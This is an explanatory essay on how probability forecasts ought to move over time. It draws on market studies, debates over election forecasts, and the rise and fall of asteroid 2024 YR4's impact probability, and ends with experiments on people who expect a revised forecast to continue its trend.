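The 3,408 volunteers moved their estimates 20% too much. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for an estimate of 50%. The amount of excess movement also differed consistently from person to person. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

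Fangraphs' probabilities moved about 7% too little. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may go wrong when the game changes or when it groups different situations together. Betfair's odds came closest to moving the right amount. They moved 4.6% too much, which fell to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

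The options result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Option prices moved more than twice as much as they should have if they were pure probabilities. But investors may pay extra for a dollar they receive when the market falls, because they need it more then, so prices reflect both beliefs and attitudes to risk. Augenblick and Lazarus calculated how much extra movement this could explain. Even if investors valued a dollar five times as much when the market's return was five points lower, prices would still have moved significantly more than the most generous limit allows. That leaves either overreaction to news or attitudes to risk that change implausibly from day to day, and they found more support for overreaction. They found no excess movement in 2016–2018.

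Excess movement also depends on how far away the outcome is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) found that betting odds and option prices move too much early on, but by about the right amount or too little near the end. For S&P 500 options, the excess movement ends about two weeks before the contract expires.

Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way a piece of news points but not how strong it is, so they react as if it were moderately strong. In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. When the decks were nearly identical, people reacted as though the card were about twice as informative as it was, but when the decks were very different, they reacted too little. Early news about a distant event is usually weak evidence, so early revisions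 are the most likely to be too large.

### Should early election odds stay near 50%?

Taleb, a former options trader, thought that theory alone could show that the 2016 election forecasts moved too much. He treated a forecast as the price of an option that pays out if a candidate's vote share passes a threshold. If a candidate is polling at 52% in a two-way race, and the final result will differ from the polls with a standard deviation of 2 points, her chance of winning is about 84%, and a one-point fall in the polls cuts it to 69%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, her chance is only 58%, and the same fall cuts it to 54%. Taleb concluded that when much can still change, forecasts should stay close to 50% and hardly move, even if the polls move a lot.

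Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepted the first half of this argument and rejected the second. For a given lead in the polls, more uncertainty does pull the forecast towards 50%. But if the race is that uncertain, the polls will also move by more than a point before election day. Each point changes the forecast less, but the polls move by more points, so the two effects roughly cancel.

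Clayton proved that in a level race where the polls follow a random walk, meaning that each day's change is independent of the ones before, the forecast halfway to the election is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. This holds whether the polls move by large or tiny amounts each day. There is therefore a 30% chance that the halfway forecast will be below 15% or above 85%. Hillary Clinton's probability on the website FiveThirtyEight ranged from 55% to 85% in the last five months of the 2016 campaign, which is unremarkable by this standard. The expected movement by the halfway point is 1/12, or a third of the 0.25 total, so two-thirds is expected in the second half.

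Taleb and the data scientist Dhruv Madeka replied in an addendum to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). They denied having said that forecasts should equal 50%, and claimed only that there is a "headwind" towards it. They objected to FiveThirtyEight's abrupt changes over short periods, and said that a move from 55% to 85% over five months was not the problem.

They also argued that if a forecast moves too much, a trader can profit by selling as it rises above its starting point and buying as it falls below. The trader's profit is the sum of the squared revisions minus the squared distance between the first estimate, p, and the outcome. That squared distance averages p(1 − p), so the strategy makes money on average exactly when the sum of squared revisions averages more than p(1 − p), which is a failure of Augenblick and Rabin's test.

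Both sides can therefore accept a limit on total movement, but Clayton is right that it does not require early forecasts to stay still. Neither side added up the squared revisions of a real forecast, so neither showed whether the 2016 forecasters broke the limit. A forecaster can break it by assuming that the polls will move less than they do, because her probabilities will then be too extreme and will tend to fall back towards 50%.

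Political prediction markets seem to have the opposite problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices on Kalshi are often too close to 50%, meaning that favourites win more often than their prices imply. The pattern also appears on Polymarket, another large prediction market. Because the finding is about calibration in markets, it doesn't show whether the statistical models of 2016 moved too much, but it gives no support to a general rule that election odds should be closer to 50%.

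### Two coins and the weight of evidence

Philosophers came to expected movement from another direction, by asking what more evidence adds when the probability stays the same. Consider one coin known to be fair, and another that might have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If the next toss is heads, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50% and the estimate for the other rises to 67%. After ten heads in a row, the figures are 50% and 92%. (For the second coin, the estimate is always the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two.)

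The estimate for the fair coin is resilient, meaning that it is expected to move little as further evidence comes in. Its expected movement over ten tosses is zero. The estimate for the other coin is not resilient. Its expected movement over ten tosses is 0.069, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

John Maynard Keynes compared a similar pair of cases in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), using two urns of black and white balls. One urn is known to hold equal numbers of each colour, and the proportions in the other are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both, but Keynes held that the argument for that figure has more weight in the first. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight. He admitted that he wasn't sure how much the weight of an argument mattered.

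Karl Popper used the example of an unchanged estimate to argue against the idea that probability measures rational belief. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of 50%. She then watches a million tosses, exactly half of which are heads, and still gives heads 50%. If probability measured her rational belief, Popper argued, a million observations would have made no difference to that belief. He called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

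The usual reply is that the million tosses changed many of her other probabilities, even though her probability of heads on the next toss stayed at 50%. At the outset, when she considered every bias equally likely, she would have given two heads in a row a chance of 1 in 3, and she now gives it 1 in 4. For ten heads in a row, her estimate falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,024. New evidence would also move her 50% much less. Ten heads at the start would have raised it by 42 points, but after a million tosses they would raise it by about 0.0005 of a point.

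Brian Skyrms defined resilience precisely in the late 1970s. His definition starts with a list of things a person might learn, excluding anything that would settle the question. The resilience of the person's estimate is one minus the largest change that anything on the list could produce. If the list covers the next ten tosses, the estimate for the fair coin has a resilience of 1, and the estimate for the unknown coin has a resilience of about 0.58.

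Skyrms's measure uses the largest possible change, however unlikely. The asteroid's 3% would score only 0.07 because the estimate could jump by 93 points, even though it will almost certainly fall by 3. Expected movement accounts for how likely each change is, so it is more useful for deciding whether to wait for evidence.

Weight and resilience usually rise together, but weight can increase without resilience. Suppose someone who thinks a coin is fair learns that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. She has more evidence than before, and her estimate of the chance of heads is still 50%, but a single toss will now move it to 0% or 100%.

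### Error bars and probabilities of probabilities

An error bar, such as "3%, probably between 1% and 5%", is a misleading way to express low resilience. An error bar on the length of a table shows where the true value probably lies. But the asteroid will either hit or miss, so its impact probability will end at 0% or 100%, both of which are outside the range.

Error bars make more sense for the coin of unknown bias, because its bias is a fixed property that many tosses would reveal. If every bias is equally likely, there is a 95% chance that the bias lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. But if nobody will toss the coin before a bet on it, the estimate will stay at 50% until then, despite the wide error bar. A ticket that pays a dollar if a single toss lands heads is worth 50 cents, the same as with the fair coin. The difference between the coins matters only to someone who could see some tosses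 first or who is betting on several tosses together.

The Japanese earthquake committee's range of 60–90% for the Nankai Trough, which reflects measurement errors, is an error bar of this kind. A resident can't tell from its width whether the figure will change much by next January, because that depends on what the committee learns or changes by then. This is partly why the researcher Gregory Lewis advises forecasters to report resilience instead of a vague range.

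Some philosophers and statisticians have objected that a probability of a probability is meaningless. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, held that there is no such thing as an unknown probability. In his view, the asteroid will hit or miss, and a person has some degree of belief that it will hit, but there is no further "real probability" for her to be unsure about. In 1954 Leonard Savage added that anyone who spreads her belief over several probabilities can average them into one, which makes probabilities of probabilities seem pointless. He also objected that if probabilities need probabilities of their own, those would seem to need a third set, and so on forever.

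These objections have some force against error bars, but not against expected movement, which doesn't assume an unknown real probability. In February, people can forecast the impact probability that an agency will publish on 1 March, as they would a temperature or a share price, and then check the forecast against the published number. NASA has made such forecasts for an asteroid by simulating its future impact probabilities, and Xi and colleagues tested their forecasts of price changes against the prices that followed.

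Savage was right that the possibilities average out to a single figure, and for future estimates that figure is the current one. But averaging discards the spread, and next month's possible estimates for the asteroid and the juror have the same average but very different spreads. The endless layers are also harmless, because a forecaster can use her current forecast of March's estimate without first predicting what next week's forecast will be.

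This reply covers only estimates that someone will revise. If the juror said she was 60% sure that her chance was 3%, there would be no later estimate before the draw to check her claim against, so it would be fair to ask what she meant.

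## Asteroid 2024 YR4: a risk that rose to 3.1% and then vanished

NASA simulated its own future estimates for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. For two months astronomers could not rule out that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The case is unusually well documented because NASA ordered a review afterwards. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) draws on interviews with 36 experts and about 900 emails, so readers can compare what the agencies told the public with what their analysts expected. Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel, wrote it on a fellowship in the NASA office that coordinated the response, so his praise for the agency deserves some caution, but his dates and figures are detailed.

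### From 0.05% to 3.1% and back

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was already fading as it moved away. Three centres calculate impact probabilities separately: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies in California, ESA's coordination centre in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy. All three soon found a small chance of a collision in 2032.

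| Date | Impact probability |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% (all three centres) |
| About 21 January 2025 | 0.55%, then 0.5% (NASA); 0.99% (ESA); 0.89% (NEODyS) |
| 27–29 January | 1.2–1.3% (joint figure) |
| Early February | 1.8–1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA); 2.8% (ESA); 2.3% (NEODyS) |
| 20 February | below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% (joint figure) |

The last figure comes from the *Final Notification* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 8 March the three centres formally ruled out an impact.

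In late January, ESA's estimate was almost twice NASA's. The agencies used largely the same observations but weighted them differently, discarded different outliers and handled timing errors differently. The difference between their estimates was about as large as the rise in NASA's figure since December. Anyone who read NASA's figure one day and ESA's the next would have seen the risk nearly double, although only the source had changed.

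The estimate rose because new observations kept shrinking the region where the asteroid could be in 2032, and Earth stayed inside it. A bright Moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). NASA's peak estimate of 3.1%, which stood for about a day, added only two new position measurements, one from a telescope in the Canary Islands and one from New Mexico. That same evening, measurements from a telescope in Arizona showed that the figure would drop to 2.5%. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile cut the probability in half, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

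The p/a bound implies that at most one in 62 asteroids that start at 0.05% will ever reach 3.1%. The rise of 2024 YR4 was therefore unusual, but it isn't suspicious, because monitoring systems add hundreds of asteroids to their risk lists every year and the public hears only about the rare one whose probability climbs.

The public might never have heard of 2024 YR4 if astronomers had observed it with radar. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached the asteroid until about 29 December, but its operators were away for the holidays and did not know that the object mattered. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. A working Arecibo could have measured the orbit by 2 January as precisely as optical telescopes and the James Webb Space Telescope had by June, with a reasonable chance of keeping the impact probability below 1%.

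The risk from a smaller asteroid could have stayed unresolved for much longer. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) considers a ten-metre asteroid on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February, while its impact probability was still above 1%. Without Webb, astronomers would have been unable to refine that estimate.

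### The Torino scale and the 1% threshold

Astronomers rate asteroid threats from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the impact probability with the asteroid's size. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1. Level 3 means that a collision is at least 1% likely and could cause local destruction, which in practice requires an asteroid more than about 50 metres across. Astronomers estimated that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres across. At the upper end of that range, its blast could have caused damage up to 50 kilometres away.

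Under the definition of level 3, an encounter less than ten years away merits attention from the public and officials, but new telescope observations will most likely move the asteroid to level 0, as a calibrated estimate of 1% implies.

Only two earlier asteroids had been rated above level 1, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). 2004 VD17 spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and Apophis spent a week at level 4 in December 2004, when its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%. Astronomers then found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery, and the longer track let them rule out the 2029 impact within days. They also searched the archives for 2024 YR4 but found no usable image from its earlier visits.

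2024 YR4 reached a higher impact probability than Apophis ever did, but a lower Torino rating, because Apophis is more than five times as wide. ESA and NASA both pointed out that, among asteroids over 30 metres, 2024 YR4 had reached the highest impact probability and stayed above 1% for the longest.

The scale has discrete levels, so a small revision can have large consequences. When the estimate rose from just under 1% to 1.3%, the asteroid jumped from level 1 to level 3. Crossing 1% also required NASA to alert other US agencies and led IAWN to issue its first warning outside an exercise. The UN then notified its member states, and press enquiries rose sharply.

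The three centres knew how much depended on this threshold. On 23 January, they agreed that their estimates could differ slightly but that "1% should be crossed at the same time", according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides by Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits at NASA's centre. ESA's estimate had been 0.99% at about the time NASA's was 0.5%. All three passed 1% on 27 January.

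The centres had good reasons to coordinate. One bad measurement could have caused an embarrassing false alarm, and different Torino ratings from NASA and ESA would have been hard to explain. But a centre that reached 1% first would have had to hold back its newest estimate until the others caught up. The simultaneous crossing could also have looked like three independent confirmations, although the centres had arranged the timing. The delay can't have been more than a few days, and the centres kept their own methods. They still disagreed at the peak, when NASA's figure was a third higher than NEODyS's.

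### What NASA expected to happen

Farnocchia used simulations to forecast his centre's future estimates of the impact probability. He took a sample of orbits that fitted the observations so far and treated each in turn as the true one. For each orbit, he simulated the observations that telescopes would make over the coming weeks, including realistic errors, and calculated the resulting impact probability. He estimated the chance that the centre's figure would pass 1% as the share of simulations in which it did.

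The martingale property gives this method a built-in check, because the simulated estimates for any future date should average out to today's.

Around the full Moon of 12 January, Farnocchia told Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, that the probability would likely reach 1% in late February or early March. He also gave her a chart showing a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. It reached 1% about three weeks earlier than he expected. On 22 January Paul Chodas, the centre's director, wrote that the estimate could reach 4–5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

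On 4 February Farnocchia presented new simulations to IAWN members in Vienna. One slide showed ten sample paths alongside the path for the best-fitting orbit, with a worst-case probability of more than 20%. According to another slide, the probability would likely fall below 0.1%, but a significant risk could remain when the asteroid faded from view in April. It would not be visible to ground-based telescopes again until 2028.

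A worst case above 20% is compatible with an estimate of about 1.9%, though it may sound alarming beside it. By the p/a bound, the chance that the estimate would rise from 1.9% to 20% was at most 9.5%.

The simulations were useful because officials had to decide whether to wait. The asteroid had met the conditions for the world's space agencies to consider planning a deflection mission: an impact probability above 1%, a size above 50 metres and a possible impact within 50 years. Their planning group met on 5 February and decided to wait until late April or early May, unless the threat grew sooner. Most of the expected change in the estimate would come before then, so waiting would probably spare them from planning an unnecessary mission.

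However, the months spent waiting would have mattered if the asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact. A NASA team later worked out that a spacecraft would ideally launch in December 2025 to inspect it well before its 2028 pass. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said current technology could not deliver such a mission in time.

After the peak, the simulations also allowed the centre to tell NASA, by 20 February, that the probability was unlikely to rise again. The centre could not have concluded this from the fall alone.

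### What the public heard

ESA had told the public in January that such a probability often rises before it drops to zero. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, warned that the risk could grow to "a couple tens of percent" by the time the asteroid faded from view, but would more likely fall below 1%. The agencies therefore disclosed the worst case, but the notification was a formal document for the UN and space agencies, and it did not include the 70% figure or the likelihood of the worst case.

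NASA made few public statements at first because it did not want to overdramatise a risk that would probably fall. ESA advised European spokespeople to be open about known facts, avoid speculation and not "pre-empt future statements". That advice makes sense for guesses about the next estimate, but less so for Farnocchia's simulations, which were based on the same observations and orbit calculations as the published 1.3%. Anyone who trusted that figure had reason to take the simulations seriously too.

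On 18 February, when ESA's estimate reached 2.8%, the agency described the rising probability as "an expected result" of better knowledge of the orbit. A rise had indeed been likely, but the average expected change had been zero. On the evidence available that day, an impact was about twice as likely as it had seemed in late January, yet a reader could have taken ESA's explanation to mean that the rise had no bearing on the danger. Richard Binzel, who devised the Torino scale, put it more neutrally in IFLScience's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 downgraded to Torino impact level zero after new observations*, saying it was natural for the chances to "bounce around a bit".

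NASA also decided not to publish a map of the impact corridor, the strip of Earth's surface where the asteroid could strike. Lindley Johnson, its former planetary defence officer, asked other organisations on 29 January not to post one either. He argued that the errors were still large and that the probability would likely soon fall. NASA staff worried that a map would leave out the much wider stretch of space where the asteroid could pass safely, which then accounted for almost 99% of the probability.

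IAWN's public notification did describe the corridor in words, as running across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. An amateur scientist then posted a fairly accurate map. A newspaper redrew the map with several countries wrongly included, and smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map might have given newspapers something accurate to copy, but it could also have frightened people in places that faced very little danger. One episode can't show which effect would have been larger.

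Borzych counted well over 100 news reports that drew on NASA staff or NASA information, and judged that most of them were factual. But his list includes a Tech Times story that called the asteroid a "world breaker", although a 60-metre rock is too small to destroy the planet. The *Express* ran the headline "NASA doubles chance of asteroid hitting Earth", which wrongly suggested that the agency had made a collision more likely.

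Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing. Borzych believes the agencies' consistent answers helped educate reporters, and he calls the episode a public relations success. But he judged this from the coverage and the agencies' own records, which can't show whether readers understood the revisions or expected the risk to keep rising.

### A 70% chance that looks too high

Farnocchia's chart is hard to reconcile with the p/a bound. Under that bound, an estimate must already be at least 0.7% to have a 70% chance of passing 1%.

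On 21 January, NASA's estimate was 0.55%, so the chance of it later reaching 1% was at most 55%. Farnocchia made the chart about nine days earlier, when the estimate was probably even lower, since his slides describe the probability as "steadily increasing" until 27 January. Borzych does not give NASA's figure for the day of the simulation. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recalculates the impact probability for several dates in January and February, but it weights the observations differently from NASA, so its results can't be used to fill in the missing figure.

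Borzych's account may place the chart too early. By 23 January the estimate was close to 1%, and a 70% chance of passing 1% would have been quite possible. But Farnocchia was then expecting to reach 1% in late February or March, which would be odd if the estimate was already that close.

Farnocchia may also have known something that the published number did not yet include. On 21 January he told NASA that the probability would climb as his team refined the existing observations. On 30 January he passed on a preview of new measurements that pointed to 1.5%, and on the evening of 18 February he knew that the next figure would be lower. Each time, the published estimate was slightly out of date, and an insider could predict which way it would move. If the same was true in mid-January, his own best estimate may have been 0.7% or more. This is plausible because ESA and NEODyS estimated 0.99% and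 0.89% a week or so later.

The 70% may instead have been the chance of any rise, rather than of a rise past 1%. That would be well within the bound, but Borzych describes the chart differently.

None of these explanations has direct support, so the gap remains unexplained. Seeing the estimate pass 1% doesn't resolve it, because an event with a 50% chance also happens half the time.

### Was the real chance far below 3.1%?

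D'Abramo's criticism of impact probabilities would apply to every figure in the table, not just the 70%. He regards W, his ratio of yearly impacts to yearly additions to the risk lists, as the "proper impact probability" of a new asteroid.

For an asteroid the size of Apophis, W is more than ten thousand times lower than the 1 in 38 impact probability that astronomers computed in December 2004. D'Abramo points out that astronomers could have used W to see from the start how the Apophis scare was likely to end.

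But W is an average over all the listed asteroids of a given size, whatever their orbits. Suppose one listed asteroid in 100,000 has a 1 in 38 chance of hitting and the others have no chance. W would then be about 1 in 4 million, but that one asteroid's chance of hitting would still be 1 in 38.

D'Abramo could reply that the Apophis alarm came suspiciously early, within the first few years of automated monitoring. By the formula he uses, an asteroid of at least 300 metres hits Earth about every 44,000 years. If computed probabilities are sound, about 38 asteroids of that size should reach an impact probability of 1 in 38 for every one that hits, so an alarm like the one for Apophis should occur only about once in 1,200 years.

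But Apophis will make a very rare approach in 2029, passing about six Earth radii from the centre of the planet. A circle of that radius has 36 times the area of Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, passes that close should be about 36 times as common as impacts. That also works out to about one every 1,200 years. The alarm came early because an extremely close pass happened to be coming up, and the 2004 calculation had correctly identified it.

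Farnocchia's slides apply the same reasoning to 2024 YR4. An asteroid of its size hits Earth about every 5,000 years, so one should reach a 1% impact probability about every 50 years. That fits reasonably well with the past 25 years, in which only 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis have reached level 3 or above. If asteroids with a computed chance of 1% really had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting, it would take about two such alerts a year to account for the impacts that occur. This assumes that astronomers find every impactor years ahead, but even if they found only one in ten, there would be an alert about every five years. One alert can't show that 1% was exactly right, but if the error were as large as D'Abramo suggests, there would probably have been more.

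His argument is stronger when there are very few observations, because the result then depends heavily on the prior, as it did for the Hayabusa spacecraft. In October 2008, astronomers discovered a small asteroid called 2008 TC3 about 20 hours before it hit Sudan. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* recalculated its impact probability from the first four observations and got a few per cent with a flat prior or one based on the known asteroid population, but about 60% with Jeffreys' prior, which favours objects close to the observer. With three more observations, the impact was almost certain.

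Astronomers had more than 200 observations of 2024 YR4 by mid-January. A prior could reduce a 1.3% chance of impact to one in a million only by making orbits that hit Earth about 13,000 times less plausible than very similar orbits that just miss it, and nothing known about asteroids justifies that. Impacts are rare because almost all asteroids are far from Earth on any given day, and the observations had already shown that this one would come close.

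D'Abramo's W is far too high for small asteroids because he assumes that surveys find every asteroid that is going to hit Earth. By his formula, asteroids at least three metres wide hit about three times every two years, but by early 2015 astronomers had found only two of any size before impact. He also cites 2008 TC3 as a success for W, because W for an asteroid of that size and the final computed probability of its impact were both close to 100%. The match is a coincidence, since W is that high only because of his assumption.

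2024 YR4's miss can't settle the argument, because a miss was about 97% likely on NASA's highest estimate and nearly certain on D'Abramo's view.

### A second rise and fall, for the Moon

As the risk to Earth disappeared, there was still a chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in December 2032. NASA put that chance at 1.7% on 24 February 2025, and further observations in March raised it to 3.8%. In May the Webb telescope made one last, very faint detection, which reduced the uncertainty in the 2032 prediction by about 20% and raised the probability to 4.3%.

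de Wit and colleagues give the numbers needed to see where that figure came from. They measure the asteroid's predicted position along a line through the region it will cross in 2032. After the May measurement, the best estimate was 269,000 kilometres from the reference point, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value was between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres, a strip 2,630 kilometres wide.

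If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of landing in the strip is its width in standard deviations times the height of the curve at that point. The middle of the strip was 0.43 standard deviations from the best estimate, where the standard bell curve has a height of about 0.364:

2,630 ÷ 23,000 × 0.364 ≈ 4.2%

This is almost exactly the published figure. The probability had been rising because the strip was so close to the best estimate that, as the curve narrowed, it grew taller there and put more of its area inside the strip.

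Telescopes on the ground could not have settled the matter until 2028, but Webb was just able to do so sooner. It detected the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when the asteroid was fainter than any near-Earth asteroid astronomers had seen before. The new best estimate was 280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of only 720 kilometres. The strip was now about 28 standard deviations away, so the probability fell to zero. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reported this on 5 March.

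The new position differed from the 2025 best estimate by only half the old standard deviation, so that prediction had been a good one. This small, unsurprising correction took the probability from 4.3% to zero because the new uncertainty was much smaller. The same measurements also ruled out a remote chance of an Earth impact in 2047 and every other possible impact in the next hundred years.

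## Why people expect a revised forecast to keep moving the same way

Someone who watched the impact probability of 2024 YR4 rise to 3.1% might have expected 4% or 5% next. But by the martingale property, the rise was no reason to expect a higher figure on average. Hohle and Teigen studied this kind of extrapolation with invented forecasts, and most of their participants expected a change to continue after seeing just two numbers.

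### Five studies of revised forecasts

In the first study, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about an invented climate scientist, Heidi Knutsen. Her 2013 report gave a 70% chance that the world would be about 3°C warmer in 2100 than in 2000. Half the students read that her figure in 2000 had been 60%, and the other half read that it had been 80%. Everyone then guessed the probability she would give in a new report ten years later. The guesses averaged 75.4% among those who saw a rise and 62.2% among those who saw a fall, although both groups had read the same 2013 forecast. The students also guessed her next forecast of sea-level rise after reading that her current one was 40 centimetres, either up from 20 or down from 60.

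The students may have reasonably suspected that scientists are slow to change their minds, in which case Knutsen's second figure may not yet have changed enough. To test this, Hohle and Teigen showed the warming forecasts to 243 Americans and told half of them that the numbers came from a computer model. In that half, 68% expected the change to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

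A third study asked 101 students in Lillehammer, Norway, about an invented expert's forecasts of grain harvests in 2100. Some saw her estimate of the minimum harvest per 1,000 square metres, and others saw her estimate of the probability that the harvest from that area would be at least 500 kilograms.

| Forecast | Earlier and latest figures | Average guess at the next figure | Expected more change in the same direction | Kept the latest figure |
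|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 3°C warming (scientist, Oslo) | 60%, then 70% | 75.4% | 78% | 7% |
| | 80%, then 70% | 62.2% | 66% | 22% |
| Sea-level rise (scientist, Oslo) | 20 cm, then 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 64% | 21% |
| | 60 cm, then 40 cm | 36.9 cm | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of 3°C warming (scientist, US) | 60%, then 70% | 76.7% | 83% | 5% |
| | 80%, then 70% | 63.8% | 65% | 13% |
| Chance of 3°C warming (computer, US) | 60%, then 70% | 69.2% | 63% | 11% |
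| | 80%, then 70% | 59.5% | 74% | 10% |
| Chance of a 500 kg harvest | 50%, then 60% | 65.3% | 73% | 9% |
| | 70%, then 60% | 48.3% | 88% | 4% |
| Minimum harvest | 400 kg, then 500 kg | 512 kg | 52% | 21% |
| | 600 kg, then 500 kg | 426 kg | 77% | 15% |

After the computer's forecast rose to 70%, most people guessed higher than 70%, but a few very low answers pulled the average guess slightly below it. Hohle and Teigen suspect that some Americans, who saw the warming given as "about 3 °C (5.4 °F)", doubted that a computer would produce such an exact value again. The grain study avoided this problem by asking about a minimum harvest. In that study, the trend effect was strong for probabilities, but when the harvest estimate rose, the majority expecting a further rise was too small to rule out chance.

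Only 16% of guesses in the first study, 10% in the second and 13% in the third repeated the latest figure, the answer Hohle and Teigen consider most reasonable. These low shares don't by themselves show that the students reasoned badly. Knutsen's next report was ten years away and she was still gathering data, so she was unlikely to arrive at exactly 70% again, and students who expected her figure to change had to pick a direction.

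The directions people picked are better evidence that the old figure influenced them. Most people who saw a rise guessed higher, and most who saw a fall guessed lower. In the American study, 172 people continued the trend and 47 reversed it. If the old figure had no influence, both groups would have split between higher and lower guesses in the same way.

Another study varied the current risk as well as the trend. A fictional institute rated the earthquake risk in three cities on a scale from 0% to 100%. Over two weeks, Westerlea's risk had risen from 20% to 35%, Brookland's had fallen from 60% to 45%, and Pryedge's had stayed at 40%. Some of the 210 American participants saw all three cities and others saw only one.

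People who saw only one city expected its next figure, two weeks later, to be 40.2% in Westerlea, 36.6% in Pryedge and 36.1% in Brookland, so Westerlea got the highest forecast despite having the lowest current risk. Those who saw all three cities could compare the levels directly, but they still expected the figures to converge on about 40%. The most common guess for both Westerlea and Brookland, where the risk had changed, was another full 15-point move. People were willing to repeat a figure that had not moved. In Pryedge, 59% of those who saw only that city expected the risk to stay at 40%.

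### Weaker effects on worry and surprise

Expecting a risk to rise did not clearly make people more worried about it. Participants in the earthquake study also rated how concerned they would be as residents, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who saw only one city, the average ratings were 4.43 for Westerlea, 4.25 for Pryedge and 4.35 for Brookland, and the differences were not significant. Among those who saw all three, worry followed the current level of risk, and Westerlea had the lowest average, 4.00.

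Hohle and Teigen conclude that the trend had little effect on worry. However, the city with the rising risk also had the lowest risk, so in the one-city groups the effects of the rising trend and the low risk could have offset each other.

The remaining study held the current danger level constant. It used the colour codes that geologists assign to landslide danger, where green is low, yellow is moderate and red is high. Seventy-eight Norwegian students read about three mountains that were all yellow now. Two weeks earlier, one had been green, one yellow and one red. The students ranked the people living below each mountain by how worried those people would be.

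Most students (61%) put the people under the formerly green mountain first, and 28% chose those under the formerly red one. They were judging other people's feelings, and the form did not allow ties, although four students commented that there should be no difference. The effect vanished when the students considered their own surprise at an actual landslide. A slide on the mountain whose risk had gone up would have been more surprising to 49%, and one on the mountain whose risk had gone down to 51%. If the students had believed that the mountain whose risk had gone up was more dangerous, a slide there should have surprised them less.

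### Later experiments

*When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2019) reported four more studies. The trend effect still appeared when participants first considered reasons for the revision, so it isn't just due to careless reading. It also appeared when the two forecasts came from different experts. Expecting a trend is harder to justify in that case, because two experts can give different forecasts when the risk has not changed, as NASA and ESA did for asteroid 2024 YR4.

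People who saw a forecast rise from 60% to 70% expected it to rise further. They did not expect this when an earlier forecast had also been 70%, so that the sequence (70%, 60%, 70%) had no single direction.

The follow-up also tested how people judge forecasters. Participants thought two forecasters who gave different probabilities agreed more when both had revised in the same direction than when they had revised in opposite directions. Hohle and Teigen also found that, when an event went on to happen, participants judged a forecast of 40% less accurate if it had come down from 50% than if it was the only forecast.

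The two forecasts of 40% get the same score on a standard measure of accuracy, the squared distance from the outcome, which is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If anything, the forecaster who started at 50% has the better overall record, because her first figure was closer to what happened. But her revision moved away from the outcome, and people seem to have held that against her. IRI was in the same position when El Niño arrived in 2015.

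Good forecasters often revise away from what ends up happening. Suppose a forecaster at 50% is equally likely to move to 60% or 40% next, and both figures are calibrated. In 100 cases, she moves up in 50, and the event happens in 30 of those. She moves down in the other 50, and the event happens in 20 of those. So in 20 of the 50 cases where the event happens, or 40%, she had lowered her forecast beforehand.

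An older experiment on the wording of forecasts may help explain the harsh judgement. As Teigen (2025) recounts, one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. In another group, who learned that the price did reach $20, two-thirds judged the first forecaster to be more right. "Possible" directs attention to the event happening and "not quite certain" to its failing to happen, and people favoured the forecaster whose wording fitted the outcome. A cut from 50% to 40% also directs attention to the event failing to happen, so people may judge it in a similar way. The oil experiment involved no revisions, so this is only an analogy.

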